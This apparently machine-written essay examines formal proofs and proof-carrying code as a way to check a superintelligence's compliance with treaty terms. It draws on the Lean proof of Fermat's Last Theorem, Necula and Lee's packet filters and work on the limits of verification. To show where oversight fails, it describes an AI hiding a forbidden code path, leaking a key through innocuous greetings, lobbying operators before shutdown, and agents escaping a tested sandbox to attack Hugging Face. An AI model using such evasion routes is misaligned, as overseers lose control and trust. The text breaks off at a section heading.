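# Machine-checkable proofs as a substitute for reading a superintelligence's code

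## Relying on code that no human can read

A machine-checkable proof is a mathematical argument that spells out every step, so that a computer program can check each one against fixed rules. Mathematicians use such proofs to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to establish that software behaves as its designers intended. Some researchers also want to use them to control AI systems whose workings people cannot follow. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue in their manifesto *Provably safe systems* (2023) that powerful AI should run only as software that comes with a proof that it meets requirements people have chosen.

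Suppose humans have reached an agreement with a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best people in practically every field. Each treaty term sets one obligation, such as never sending data to a machine outside an agreed list. The humans want to know whether the AI keeps that term, and the AI hands over its complete code, hundreds of millions of lines in a style no programmer has seen before.

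Disclosure of that kind helps the humans very little. People already miss many faults in ordinary programs, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, expects that it will be very hard to judge a whole code base written by a language model. Leike proposes using a second model to point out suspected bugs, since a person can confirm a bug far more easily than find one. This helps with mistakes but much less with the treaty, because a list of confirmed bugs, however long, does not establish that no others remain. An AI that meant to cheat would need only one forbidden path, which it could put anywhere, so the readers would have to check all the code.

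Testing has the same problem, because a program that behaves well in a million trials may misbehave on a date or a message that the trials left out. The humans could ask the AI to explain its code, but the explanation would come from the system they are inspecting. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a capable adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs, and conclude that only mathematical proof deserves full trust.

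A proof gives the humans much less to examine. Along with its code, the AI supplies a proof that the code never sends data off the list, whatever inputs it receives. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. The humans use a small program to check the proof, then accept or reject the code based on the result. They don't need to understand the code or trust the AI. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the AI may write the code and the proof but never the checking program, and people remain in charge of the requirements.

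### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by an explicit rule of logic. Proofs in journals skip whatever an expert would find obvious. A person could in principle check a formal proof by hand, but it has so many steps that computers do the checking, as the mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

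The prover produces the proof. In the treaty case, the prover is the superintelligence, which the humans do not trust. The proof checker is the program that accepts or rejects the proof. Most people encounter a checker as part of a proof assistant, a larger program that also helps with writing proofs, such as Lean or Rocq (until recently Coq). The part of a proof assistant that does the checking is called the kernel. Its designers try to keep it small enough for people to inspect, an aim called the de Bruijn criterion.

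Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a theorem that fits on one line of Lean:

```lean
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The theorem is named `demo_honest`. Its statement is between the colon and `:=`, and its proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself. The checker accepts the proof only if it can confirm that both sides of 2 + 2 = 4 come to the same number. Lean defines whole numbers using 0 and an operation "next", so 2 is next(next(0)). It defines addition with two rules, a + 0 = a and a + next(b) = next(a + b). Applying the second rule twice turns 2 + 2 into next(next(2 + 0)), and the first rule turns that into next(next(2)), which is 4. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the checker rejects the proof.

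For software, the statement to prove is a specification, which describes precisely, in a formal language, what a program must or must not do. Take a program that receives a whole number n and returns n + n, with the specification that the output is always even. A tester could try a thousand numbers, but a proof covers every whole number, because n + n is twice n and any number that is twice a whole number is even. The treaty term about data is also a claim about every input, though its proof would be far longer.

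Engineers have used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, though even experts find the work slow and error-prone (Galois, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*). The work has since shifted to AI. In September 2026, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that nobody needs to write Lean code any more, because AI will generate it.

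### Finding a proof and checking one

The proposal depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. If a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each step, someone looking for it faces 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences, and finding the right one may take genius. A checker only has to examine the 50 steps of one sequence, so it does not have to match the prover's intelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a proof system whose checker takes up about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

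This asymmetry holds for finished proofs, but people sometimes apply it too broadly. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* includes a website such as Instagram among the things that take years to build and moments to check. Someone can check in moments whether the pages load, but not whether the code contains a hidden way in for an intruder.

Multiplying two 1000-digit primes is easy, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes recovering them from the product alone as practically impossible, though checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Code without a proof resembles the product without its factors, because it can be easy to make and very hard to judge until its maker supplies the evidence.

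Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running, and later work extended this to nearly every interesting question about what programs do. These results do not rule out checking a superintelligence's code, because humans do not need a method that works for every program. They can refuse any program that arrives without a valid proof of good behaviour. The AI then has to write programs it can prove things about, and it may have to give up designs that work well but are too hard to prove safe.

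Proof length is a more practical limit. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because real computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof must have some way of failing. This seems right in principle, but the only available proof might amount to going through the states one at a time, and 300 bits of memory already have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Even an automated checker needs memory and time to process a proof that long.

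### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Its history gives some idea of how much work it takes to check a proof by reading it. A prize announced in 1908 drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles needed a year to repair it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor. The version Wiles published in 1995 has 129 pages, and verifying it took months of painstaking work, according to *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026).

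In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in Lean in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. By comparison, Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, at some 500,000 lines and 20 years of human work. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities and wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal.

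Nobody will read the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in full. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, it would take about 18 years, and Anthropic stripped out the comments before publication. But a person can read the theorem's statement, which *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) prints in four short lines. A few months earlier, *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) had used Fermat's theorem to illustrate this division of labour, in which the verifier checks the proof and a human checks that it proves the right statement. The human check matters because a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

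Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, then built them as a single project. That build fails unless the final theorem rests on Lean's three standard axioms, which Lean's main mathematical library also assumes without proof. The team then ran two outside tools on the files. The first, comparator, confirmed that the statement matched a reference version and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. The second, nanoda, is an independent rewrite of the kernel in another programming language. It also accepted everything.

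Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, also tried to check the proof. Buzzard describes the attempt in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. The files went into a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer where a hostile program can do no damage, but the computer quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that no verdict was possible until the code compiled. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof passed the check there. An earlier post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), reports that the proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's mathematical library. Anthropic reports that a clean build took 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine about the size of the one it lent Buzzard.

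Six hours of machine checking is much shorter than months of expert reading, though Buzzard checked Anthropic's proof on a machine that Anthropic supplied. This is harmless between colleagues, but it would be a serious weakness if a superintelligence supplied the machine used to check its proofs. The people checking would want large computers of their own.

The Fermat case also makes the method look a little better than it is. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was sound, and wrote that the formalization "tells us essentially nothing" about the mathematics. Claude followed an approach that human mathematicians had developed in the 1990s, whereas a proof about a superintelligence's code would have no such literature to follow. But AI also produces formal proofs of new results. Four days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced a new theorem about the Navier–Stokes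 equations of fluid flow, which Hales notes came with a Lean proof.

### What a reader notices

Someone who reads code may discover something that nobody had thought to ask about, which a checker can't do because it only returns a yes or no to one question.

Asher compared parts of the Fermat proof with the papers behind it, using one AI agent to make each comparison and a second to challenge it. The comparisons established no error in the mathematics, but they showed that several intermediate results are narrower than the published ones or rest on different definitions. For example, the proof depends on showing that a certain curve is "modular". The paper defines this through geometric relations between curves, while the Lean files require two lists of numbers to agree, and Asher did not find a formal link between the two definitions. The difference does not undermine the proof of Fermat's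 Last Theorem, but it would matter to anyone who used the intermediate results for another purpose, and Lean's acceptance of the proof does not reveal it.

Readers also notice where ideas come from. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a complaint by the mathematician Alvaro Lozano-Robledo about some examples that Claude had found. Somebody had to reverse-engineer them to discover that they used earlier work by Noam Elkies and others. A proof checker would not have revealed this, because examples can be correct without crediting the work they draw on.

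An inspector who could read the superintelligence's code might happen to find a routine that gathers information about the negotiators. If the agreement does not mention such a routine, the checker will accept the program that contains it. This seems to be the largest loss in replacing code reading with proof checking, and a better checker would not fix it.

Reading at this scale is hardly a real alternative. Miranda reports a colleague's worry that models write faster than people can read, so people skim the output and trust it. Buzzard combined proof checking with reading. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he was wary of an AI that might exploit some flaw in Lean, so he asked an agent to flag every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof, then read the 100 or so lines it returned. This was a sensible check, provided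 the agent flagged the right lines. Anthropic does not think a formal proof should replace an exposition that people can understand, but grants that formal proof may be the only feasible way to keep up with AI-generated mathematics.

An agreement with a superintelligence would ask for more than Fermat's theorem did, because the theorem was precise from the start and concerns no physical machine. People who wanted to rely on proofs would have to do the following, in this order:

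1. Pick out the treaty terms that a formal language can express.
2. Write the specification, and make sure that it captures what the parties meant.
3. Choose a proof checker that a much cleverer prover cannot fool.
4. Obtain a proof about a system that came out of training, with no programmer behind its rules.
5. Establish that the machine in operation runs the program that the proof is about.
6. Renew the proof whenever the system changes.

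## How a proof stands in for an inspection, step by step

Proof-carrying code began with a practical problem in operating systems. The core of an operating system can reach all of a computer's memory, so a faulty or hostile program there can do almost anything. But some applications work much faster if they can place a little of their own code in the core. A network monitor, for example, may install a packet filter, a short routine that examines each packet of network data and selects the ones the monitor should receive. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed a way to accept such code from an untrusted source.

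The existing methods either slowed the filter down or didn't show that it was safe. Operating systems usually ran filters through an interpreter, which checked each instruction as it came up. Another method added a check to the code before each memory access. A digital signature avoided these delays but only showed who had produced a program, which could still be unsafe. Necula and Lee wanted to do all the checking once, before the program first ran.

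### From a safety policy to running code

The recipient starts by publishing a safety policy. Its main part describes an imaginary version of the processor that checks whether the policy permits each memory access and stops if it does not. The real processor will read from any address without this check. A program is safe if it can never make the imaginary processor stop for this reason. The policy also states what the supplier may assume when the program starts, for instance that a certain register (a storage slot inside the processor) holds the address of a packet at least 64 bytes long. Finally, it lists the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use.

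The packet-filter policy allows a filter to read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, but to write only to the scratch memory. Jumps may only go forwards, so every filter terminates.

Next, a program called a verification-condition generator turns the code into a logical formula. It works backwards from the last instruction, finding what must be true before each instruction for the rest of the program to run without being stopped by a failed check. The formula it reaches at the first instruction is the verification condition, which amounts to the claim that every check will succeed from any permitted starting state.

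The supplier has to prove the formula but can use any method. Necula and Lee used their own theorem prover, which they call a toy. It took 5 to 10 seconds for each filter. When it got stuck, the programmer gave it a missing fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. This did no harm while the same people played both roles. An untrusted supplier would have to prove such facts, because a single false one can make every formula provable.

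The recipient then runs the generator again on the code that arrived and checks that the supplier's proof proves the resulting formula. Without this second run, the supplier could send a hostile program with a valid proof about a harmless one. The second run also protects against tampering. If someone alters the code on the way, the formula will almost certainly change, and the old proof will no longer prove it. If the proof still proves the formula, the altered code is safe too. After a successful check, the code runs at full speed with no further checks.

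### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the method on four filters they wrote by hand in assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check proof (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
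| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. On 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network, the filters ran about ten times as fast as interpreted ones and about 25% faster than filters with added checks. Checking a proof takes time at the start, but the TCP filter made up for this by running faster. At the network's rate of 1,000 packets a second, it did so after about one second (1,200 packets) compared with the interpreter, and after about half a minute (28,000 packets) compared with the filter with added checks.

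These are small programs without loops, checked against a narrow policy. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a property that stays true each time the loop repeats. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction routine with a loop. Its proof took only 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the invariant by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. The experiment is therefore good evidence that proofs can be checked quickly, but weak evidence about large programs. However, finding invariants is the supplier's job, and a superintelligence would presumably be far better at it than a toy theorem prover.

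### A spending limit

Suppose a treaty term allows the AI's program to spend at most L = 10<sup>19</sup> units of some resource. The program keeps a running total in a 64-bit variable called `spent`, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, or about 1.84 × 10<sup>19</sup>. It handles each payment like this:

```
if spent + cost ≤ L then
    spent := spent + cost
    pay(cost)
```

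Most readers would approve this code, but its addition can overflow. When a 64-bit sum reaches 2<sup>64</sup> or more, the processor drops 2<sup>64</sup> from the result. Suppose `spent` is 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> and a payment of 9.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> comes in. The true sum is 1.85 × 10<sup>19</sup>, far over the limit, but the processor computes about 5.3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so the test passes and the program pays.

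A tester could easily miss this. With 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> already spent, the program correctly allows payments up to 10<sup>18</sup> and refuses larger ones up to about 9.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Above that, it accepts every payment that fits into 64 bits. A tester who tried one payment slightly over the limit and another several times too large would see the program refuse both.

A prover cannot miss it, because the policy defines addition as the processor performs it. Let `total` be the true sum of all payments, an ordinary whole number of any size, and write ⊕ for 64-bit addition. The program is safe only if the following holds for all values:

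```
if  total = spent  and  total ≤ L  and  spent ⊕ cost ≤ L
then  total + cost ≤ L
```

The values above satisfy all three conditions in the first line but violate the second line, so the formula is false. Even a superintelligence cannot write a proof of it that a sound checker will accept.

The repair is to replace the test with `cost ≤ L − spent`. To prove the new program safe, the supplier offers the invariant "`spent` = `total`, and `total` ≤ L". Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, give three conditions that an invariant must meet, and this one meets them all:

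1. It holds at the start, when both numbers are 0.
2. No step destroys it. Since `spent` is at most L, the subtraction L − `spent` gives a number between 0 and L and cannot wrap. If the test fails, nothing changes. If it passes, `spent` + `cost` is at most L, which is less than 2<sup>64</sup>, so the addition cannot wrap either. The new `spent` therefore equals the new `total`, and both are still within the limit.
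3. It rules out a violation, because it includes `total` ≤ L.

Each condition concerns one state or one step, but together they cover every sequence of payments, however long. In the example, L − `spent` is 10<sup>18</sup>, so the program refuses the payment of 9.5 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

In a real program, these three lines would sit among hundreds of millions of others, and the proof would also have to show that none of the others makes payments by another route or overwrites `spent`. The recipient also has to write the policy carefully. If it had limited `spent` instead of `total`, the faulty program would have come with a valid proof, because `spent` is only 5.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> after wrapping round.

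### Why passed tests do not add up to a proof

Kang and Kim illustrate the limits of testing with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents on hacking tasks inside an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents combined several unknown flaws in a way the tests had not covered and got out through a component that fetched software packages. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

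A much more capable tester would not remove the problem. Kang and Kim prove that any automatic search for violations that eventually stops will report "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. This holds whether the search tries inputs in order or is guided by a model trained on every known attack.

Under Kang and Kim's strict standard, a claim that isn't proved isn't assured at all. Engineers routinely and reasonably rely on weaker evidence for structures such as bridges, which can't search for the conditions nobody tested. A superintelligence that wanted to cheat could search for those conditions, so the strict standard is more appropriate for a treaty.

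### Proving safety from the instructions themselves

In the 1996 design, the recipient must trust the verification-condition generator. If the generator has a bug, the supplier may prove the wrong formula and the recipient may accept the proof. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) removes the generator and has the supplier prove safety directly from a description of what each machine instruction does.

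Appel represents the state of the machine as a pair (r, m), where r gives the contents of every register and m the contents of every memory address. Each instruction is a relation between the state before it and the state after it, (r′, m′). An instruction that loads a value from memory into register i, using an address in register j plus a fixed offset c, looks like this:

```
r′(i) = m(r(j) + c)              register i receives the value
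readable(r(j) + c)               the policy permits the address
r′(x) = r(x)  for every x ≠ i    other registers stay the same
m′ = m                           memory stays the same
```

The second line contains the safety policy. If the policy does not permit the address, no next state satisfies the relation, and the described machine is stuck. A program is safe if, wherever it sits in memory, every state it can reach has a next state. In the spending example, the recipient would describe the payment instruction so that there is no next state when `total` + `cost` exceeds L.

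Appel's group described only part of the Sparc processor's instruction set, and under the definition any instruction they left out is illegal. An omission may therefore force the supplier to write the program differently, but it cannot let an unsafe program through.

This version suits strange code better than earlier systems. Many of those had a built-in type system, a set of rules about what kind of data each part of a program may hold, and could only accept programs whose safety followed from those rules. In Appel's version, the supplier may invent a new kind of safety argument, provided it defines every concept and proves every step from basic logic and arithmetic, so a superintelligence could use methods no human has thought of.

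The foundational system also leaves less code to trust. In *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, Wu, Appel and Stump (2003) count 2,668 lines of trusted code in it, compared with about 26,000 in a later system of Necula's. But its proofs could be 1,000 times as large as the program.

### From packet filters to a superintelligence

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the approach from single programs to the machines that run them and the actions those machines take. The first layer of their scheme is proof-carrying code, and the second is provably compliant hardware, such as a graphics processor that runs a program only if it comes with a valid proof. They want an industry standard requiring this of all sufficiently powerful hardware.

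The third layer is a set of rules called provable contracts. Secure hardware checks these rules before it carries out a physical action. In the spending example, the device that releases the resource could itself require a proof that the total stays within L before each release. Meta-contracts sit above these contracts and govern how people may create or change them, for example by a defined voting procedure.

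Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a deadly virus. Under their scheme, the design software would not produce a design without a proof that it was safe for humans, data centres would not run uncertified AI programs, DNA synthesis machines would not fill the order, and the drones meant to release the virus would not fly. The group would have to get past all of these barriers. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the scheme first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

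The barriers differ greatly in difficulty. A processor that checks a proof before running a program does what Necula and Lee's recipient did, but in hardware. A proof that a molecule is safe for humans would need a formal description of what the molecule does in a human body, which the 1996 work does not help provide. Hardware enforcement also depends on how many processors have the check, since a group could run its program on processors without it. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify easily.

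### Safe programs that the checker must refuse

Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will stop, and Henry Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A recipient can avoid both limits by refusing every program that comes without a proof, but this means refusing some safe programs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out what these theorems imply for a gatekeeper who decides which programs may run.

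A program that searches for a solution to a puzzle, and does something forbidden only if it finds one, is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper who could certify every safe program of this kind could also identify every computation that never finishes, and Turing proved that no method can do this. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and breaks the rule if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so certifying the program would mean proving the conjecture.

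Every sound checker also fails to approve at least one safe program of roughly the checker's own size. That program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and breaks the safety rule if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and break the rule, so the checker would have approved an unsafe program. A sound checker therefore accepts no such proof, which means the search never ends and the program never breaks the rule.

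The recipient will reject infinitely many safe programs, although these may be rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple test language, and for 98.2% of them, sound methods determined whether the program was safe. Such short programs are weak evidence about a superintelligence's code, but the result suggests that the theorem matters mainly for programs built to defeat the checker.

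For rules of the form "never do X", the supplier can usually recover what it loses. Necula and Lee point out that a supplier who cannot find a proof can add checks to the program until the proof becomes easy. The Goldbach program could pass every message through a guard that blocks forbidden ones. If the original program was safe, the guarded version behaves the same way but a little more slowly. Its proof doesn't depend on Goldbach's conjecture, but it must show that nothing can bypass the guard. The weakness in July was that the agents got out by a route that didn't pass through the environment's monitor.

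A guard can't help with a duty such as "answer every request eventually", because no finite record can show whether a program meets it. A future request may go unanswered, and an overdue answer may still come. A deadline makes the rule checkable, but Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right about what programs do within a deadline must, for some programs, work for about as long as the deadline itself. Relying on the supplier's proof avoids this work, but again means refusing some programs that would have met the deadline.

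### True claims without a proof

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems also limit what can be proved. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and some of these are statements that a program is safe. For example, a program could search all possible proofs in the checker's own system and break the rule if it found a proof of 0 = 1. It is safe exactly if the system is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The recipient would have to refuse this program too, or accept a proof in a stronger system. A related result, Löb's theorem, causes difficulties for AI systems that reason about their own successors.

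The same theorems mean that the recipient must assume that the system is consistent. Kang and Kim show that, for safety claims, consistency is enough. Suppose the system proved a false safety claim. Some finite run of the program would break the rule, and the system could prove this by following the run step by step. It would then prove both the claim and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. With proofs, the recipient can therefore rely on one assumption for all programs instead of having to trust each new program separately. For the standard systems, logicians have studied that assumption for about a century.

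Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a more sweeping limit, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain level of complexity. The supporting theorem concerns proofs that a piece of behaviour is both compliant and highly complex. High Kolmogorov complexity is hard to prove, but a recipient doesn't need to prove it. For example, if a rule requires every reply to be shorter than 1,000 words, a checker can certify any compliant reply by counting its words, however complex the reply is. The theorem therefore does not establish the limit Hasan claims.

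### Proofs that are too long to check

A proof can exist and still be too long to use. Necula and Lee note that proofs in their system can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Each "if" can double the number of paths through the code, so 40 in a row may give about a trillion. Invariants help here too, because they divide the program into pieces that the supplier can prove separately. There is no general formula for how long a proof might have to be, given the length of the claim. If there were, a computer could decide whether any claim is provable by trying every proof up to that length. The mathematician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every claim.

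The size of a proof also depends heavily on its format. Wu and colleagues report that an early format of Necula's gave proofs about four times the size of the program. Necula later had the checker search for the proof itself, guided by a string of hints from the supplier that was only about an eighth the size of the machine code. At these ratios, a one-gigabyte program would need 4 gigabytes of proof or 125 megabytes of hints, while the early foundational system would need a terabyte. Wu and colleagues combined the approaches. In their system, the supplier sends a set of checking rules, proves once that the rules are sound, and then needs only a short proof for each program. This added 366 lines to the trusted code.

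If even the shortest usable proof is too long to read, the recipient could question the prover instead, in what computer scientists call an interactive proof. Suppose a prover claims that two large networks differ in shape, and not just in the labels on their points. The recipient secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the shapes differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either network, so the prover can only guess and has less than one chance in a million of answering 20 such questions correctly.

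Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that a weak verifier, by exchanging messages with a prover, can check any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if it runs for an extremely long time. A superintelligence could use such methods to show humans that a proof checker would accept an enormous formal proof, without their having to process the proof. The humans would be extremely confident, though not certain, of the result, and they would have to keep their random choices secret or unpredictable until the prover had committed itself.

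*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes two levels of protection against a cheating prover. Statistical soundness means that even a prover with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of succeeding. Computational soundness protects only against provers that cannot solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. The fastest and most convenient protocols, some already in wide use, offer only computational soundness. This is a drawback with a superintelligence, which might find a quick way to solve problems that people only believe to be hard. Humans would do better to accept slower protocols with statistical soundness where they can.

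Chen and colleagues also deal with computations that consult an outside source, such as a database or a human judge. No interactive proof works efficiently for all of these, because the verifier has to check every answer from the source if the result depends on all of them. Chen and colleagues found protocols for two special cases. In the first, the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern (a polynomial of low degree), and the verifier needs to consult the source only once. A stored database can be put into this form, though human judgment presumably cannot.

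The second case requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers. If more than 1% of them are false, a sample of 1,000 will miss all the false ones less than once in 20,000 tries. The prover must also commit to its answers in advance, using a kind of checksum, so that it cannot adjust them to suit the questions.

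Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment, since people make mistakes anyway, and suggest asking several people and taking the majority view. That works poorly for a treaty term that forbids something outright. If human judges must confirm that none of a million messages was harmful, one changed verdict reverses the result, so the computation is not robust. Asking ten judges about each message doesn't help much, because an error on a single message still reverses the result, and the verifier would need roughly as many judgments as there are messages. A term that allowed up to 5% of messages to be harmful would be much easier to check this way, as long as the true share was well below the limit.

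## Which terms of an agreement can be stated formally

Necula and Lee's packet filters had to obey rules about memory addresses, which are easy to write down exactly. The terms people would want from a superintelligence range from a cap on computation to a ban on manipulating anyone, and a proof can only cover a term that someone has turned into a formula. Three questions help to sort them:

1. Can people define the term using only the program's own state, inputs and outputs?
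2. Does the term need a model of the physical world?
3. Does it rest on a human concept that has no agreed definition?

If people can define a term from the program alone, the proof needs only a description of the processor, such as Appel's, and it holds whatever the outside world is like. If the term concerns events outside the program, the proof is only as reliable as the model of those events. If the term depends on a disputed concept, people must agree on a definition before there is anything to prove.

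*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between a program and its surroundings. The paper points out that without a model of the world, people can only verify claims that relate inputs to outputs, although they often care about outcomes. "Send at most 100 messages a day" is a claim about outputs, while "do not start a panic" is about an outcome. The paper also ranks world models by how much safety each would give, and it ranks having no model highest because the specification then holds in every possible world.

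| Term | Definable from the program alone? | Needs a physical model? | Rests on a disputed concept? | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay under a compute limit | Yes, for one program | For a total across machines | No | Never |
| Do not write to named systems | Yes | For indirect routes | No | Never |
| Pass no information from A to B | Yes | For leaks through the hardware | No | Comparison between runs |
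| Act only with a human signature | Yes | To establish who used the key | If the signer must understand the action | Never |
| Make no copies of itself | Only a substitute | For copies made elsewhere | Yes, "copy" | Never |
| Stop on a shutdown signal | Yes | To establish that the signal arrives | If the term also bans resistance | Eventually, or never with a deadline |
| Report truthfully | For reports on its own records | For all other reports | If true but misleading reports count | Never, for records |
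| Do not harm or manipulate people | No | Yes | Yes | None agreed |

Most of these terms have a core that people can define from the program alone. Negotiators could demand a proof of that core and look for other safeguards for the rest, which people can't define this way.

### "Never", "eventually" and comparisons between runs

The usual language for such terms is temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Its formulas describe runs, where a run is the whole sequence of states that a program passes through. Three of the terms look like this:

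```
compute limit    always ( operations ≤ L )
named systems    always ( if the program writes to s, s is not on the list )
signature        always ( if the program takes action a, it has already
                          received a valid signature on a )
```

Each of these terms forbids something. A program that breaks one does so at a definite moment, and a record up to that moment is enough to show the violation. The supplier can use an invariant to prove that the program obeys such a term, as in the spending example.

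The formulas cover less than a negotiator might assume. The variable `operations` counts the work of one program, so a cap on the AI's total computation also needs a model of which programs are running on which machines. A program that never writes to a banned system may still send it data through a permitted system that forwards the message. A list of permitted systems is safer than a list of banned ones, but somebody still has to know what the permitted systems do with the data they receive.

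What the signature term guarantees depends on the text people sign. If they sign only the words "transfer one million", the program could repeat the transfer every day using that one signature, so the signed text should include a serial number that can be used only once. Even then, the proof establishes only that the program checked a signature. A thief may have used the key, the signer may not have understood the action, and a superintelligence might learn to forge signatures that people consider unforgeable. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI attach a formal proof to each answer it gives, and it also leaves the authenticity of the inputs outside the guarantee.

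A shutdown term requires something to happen. There are two ways to write it:

```
no deadline      always ( if stop is on, the program eventually halts )
deadline         always ( if stop has been on for 5 seconds, the program has halted )
```

If an agreement requires a program to halt after a signal but sets no deadline, a program that halts a thousand years later complies. To prove that the program will eventually halt, the supplier must show progress, and an invariant is not enough for that. The standard method is to find a whole number that falls with every step after the signal and cannot go below zero. If the program closes its open files one at a time and then halts, that number can be the count of open files. A program with 200 open files then halts after 201 steps, provided that it opens no new ones and the processor keeps running it. Adding a deadline turns the term into a claim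 that the program never runs past a given time, but the proof then needs a figure for the processor's speed.

Specialists call "never" claims safety properties and "eventually" claims liveness properties. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for whatever correct behaviour matters most.

Neither version of the shutdown term restricts what the program does before the signal. The program could spend a week trying to persuade the operators not to send the signal, and still comply by halting on time if they sent it. Replacing the term with "always follow human instructions" would not help, because according to Dalrymple and colleagues, that requirement has the same difficulties as a ban on harm.

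A ban on passing information from A to B has a different logical form, because no single run can break it. Suppose a program sends B a short message every day. It begins with "Good morning" if the next bit of a secret key is 1, and with "Hello" if it is 0. After 128 days, B has a 128-bit key. Every message is harmless, and an inspector with the complete record could not tell this program from one that picks its greetings at random. The violation lies in how the messages would have changed if the key had been different, so the formula has to compare two runs:

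```
for every pair of runs:
  if    all inputs except A are the same in both runs
  then  everything the program sends to B is the same in both runs
```

The supplier can reduce this to a more familiar problem by imagining two copies of the program running side by side, with different values for A. The claim is then that the two copies never send B different messages, which is a "never" claim about a program twice the size. A proof about the whole program can express a term of this kind, but the definition of compliance that Avni and colleagues use can't, because it covers only one input and one output at a time.

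The strict version often forbids too much. Suppose A is a list of ten salaries and B is entitled to their average. The average depends on A, so people must weaken the formula to compare only runs in which the averages are equal. Then B can learn only the average, but even this may reveal more than the parties expect. If the average is 3,000 in May and 2,900 in June, after one person leaves and the others' pay stays the same, B can work out that the person who left earned 3,900. The proof would still be valid, because the parties allowed B to learn both averages.

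### Copies, reports and harm

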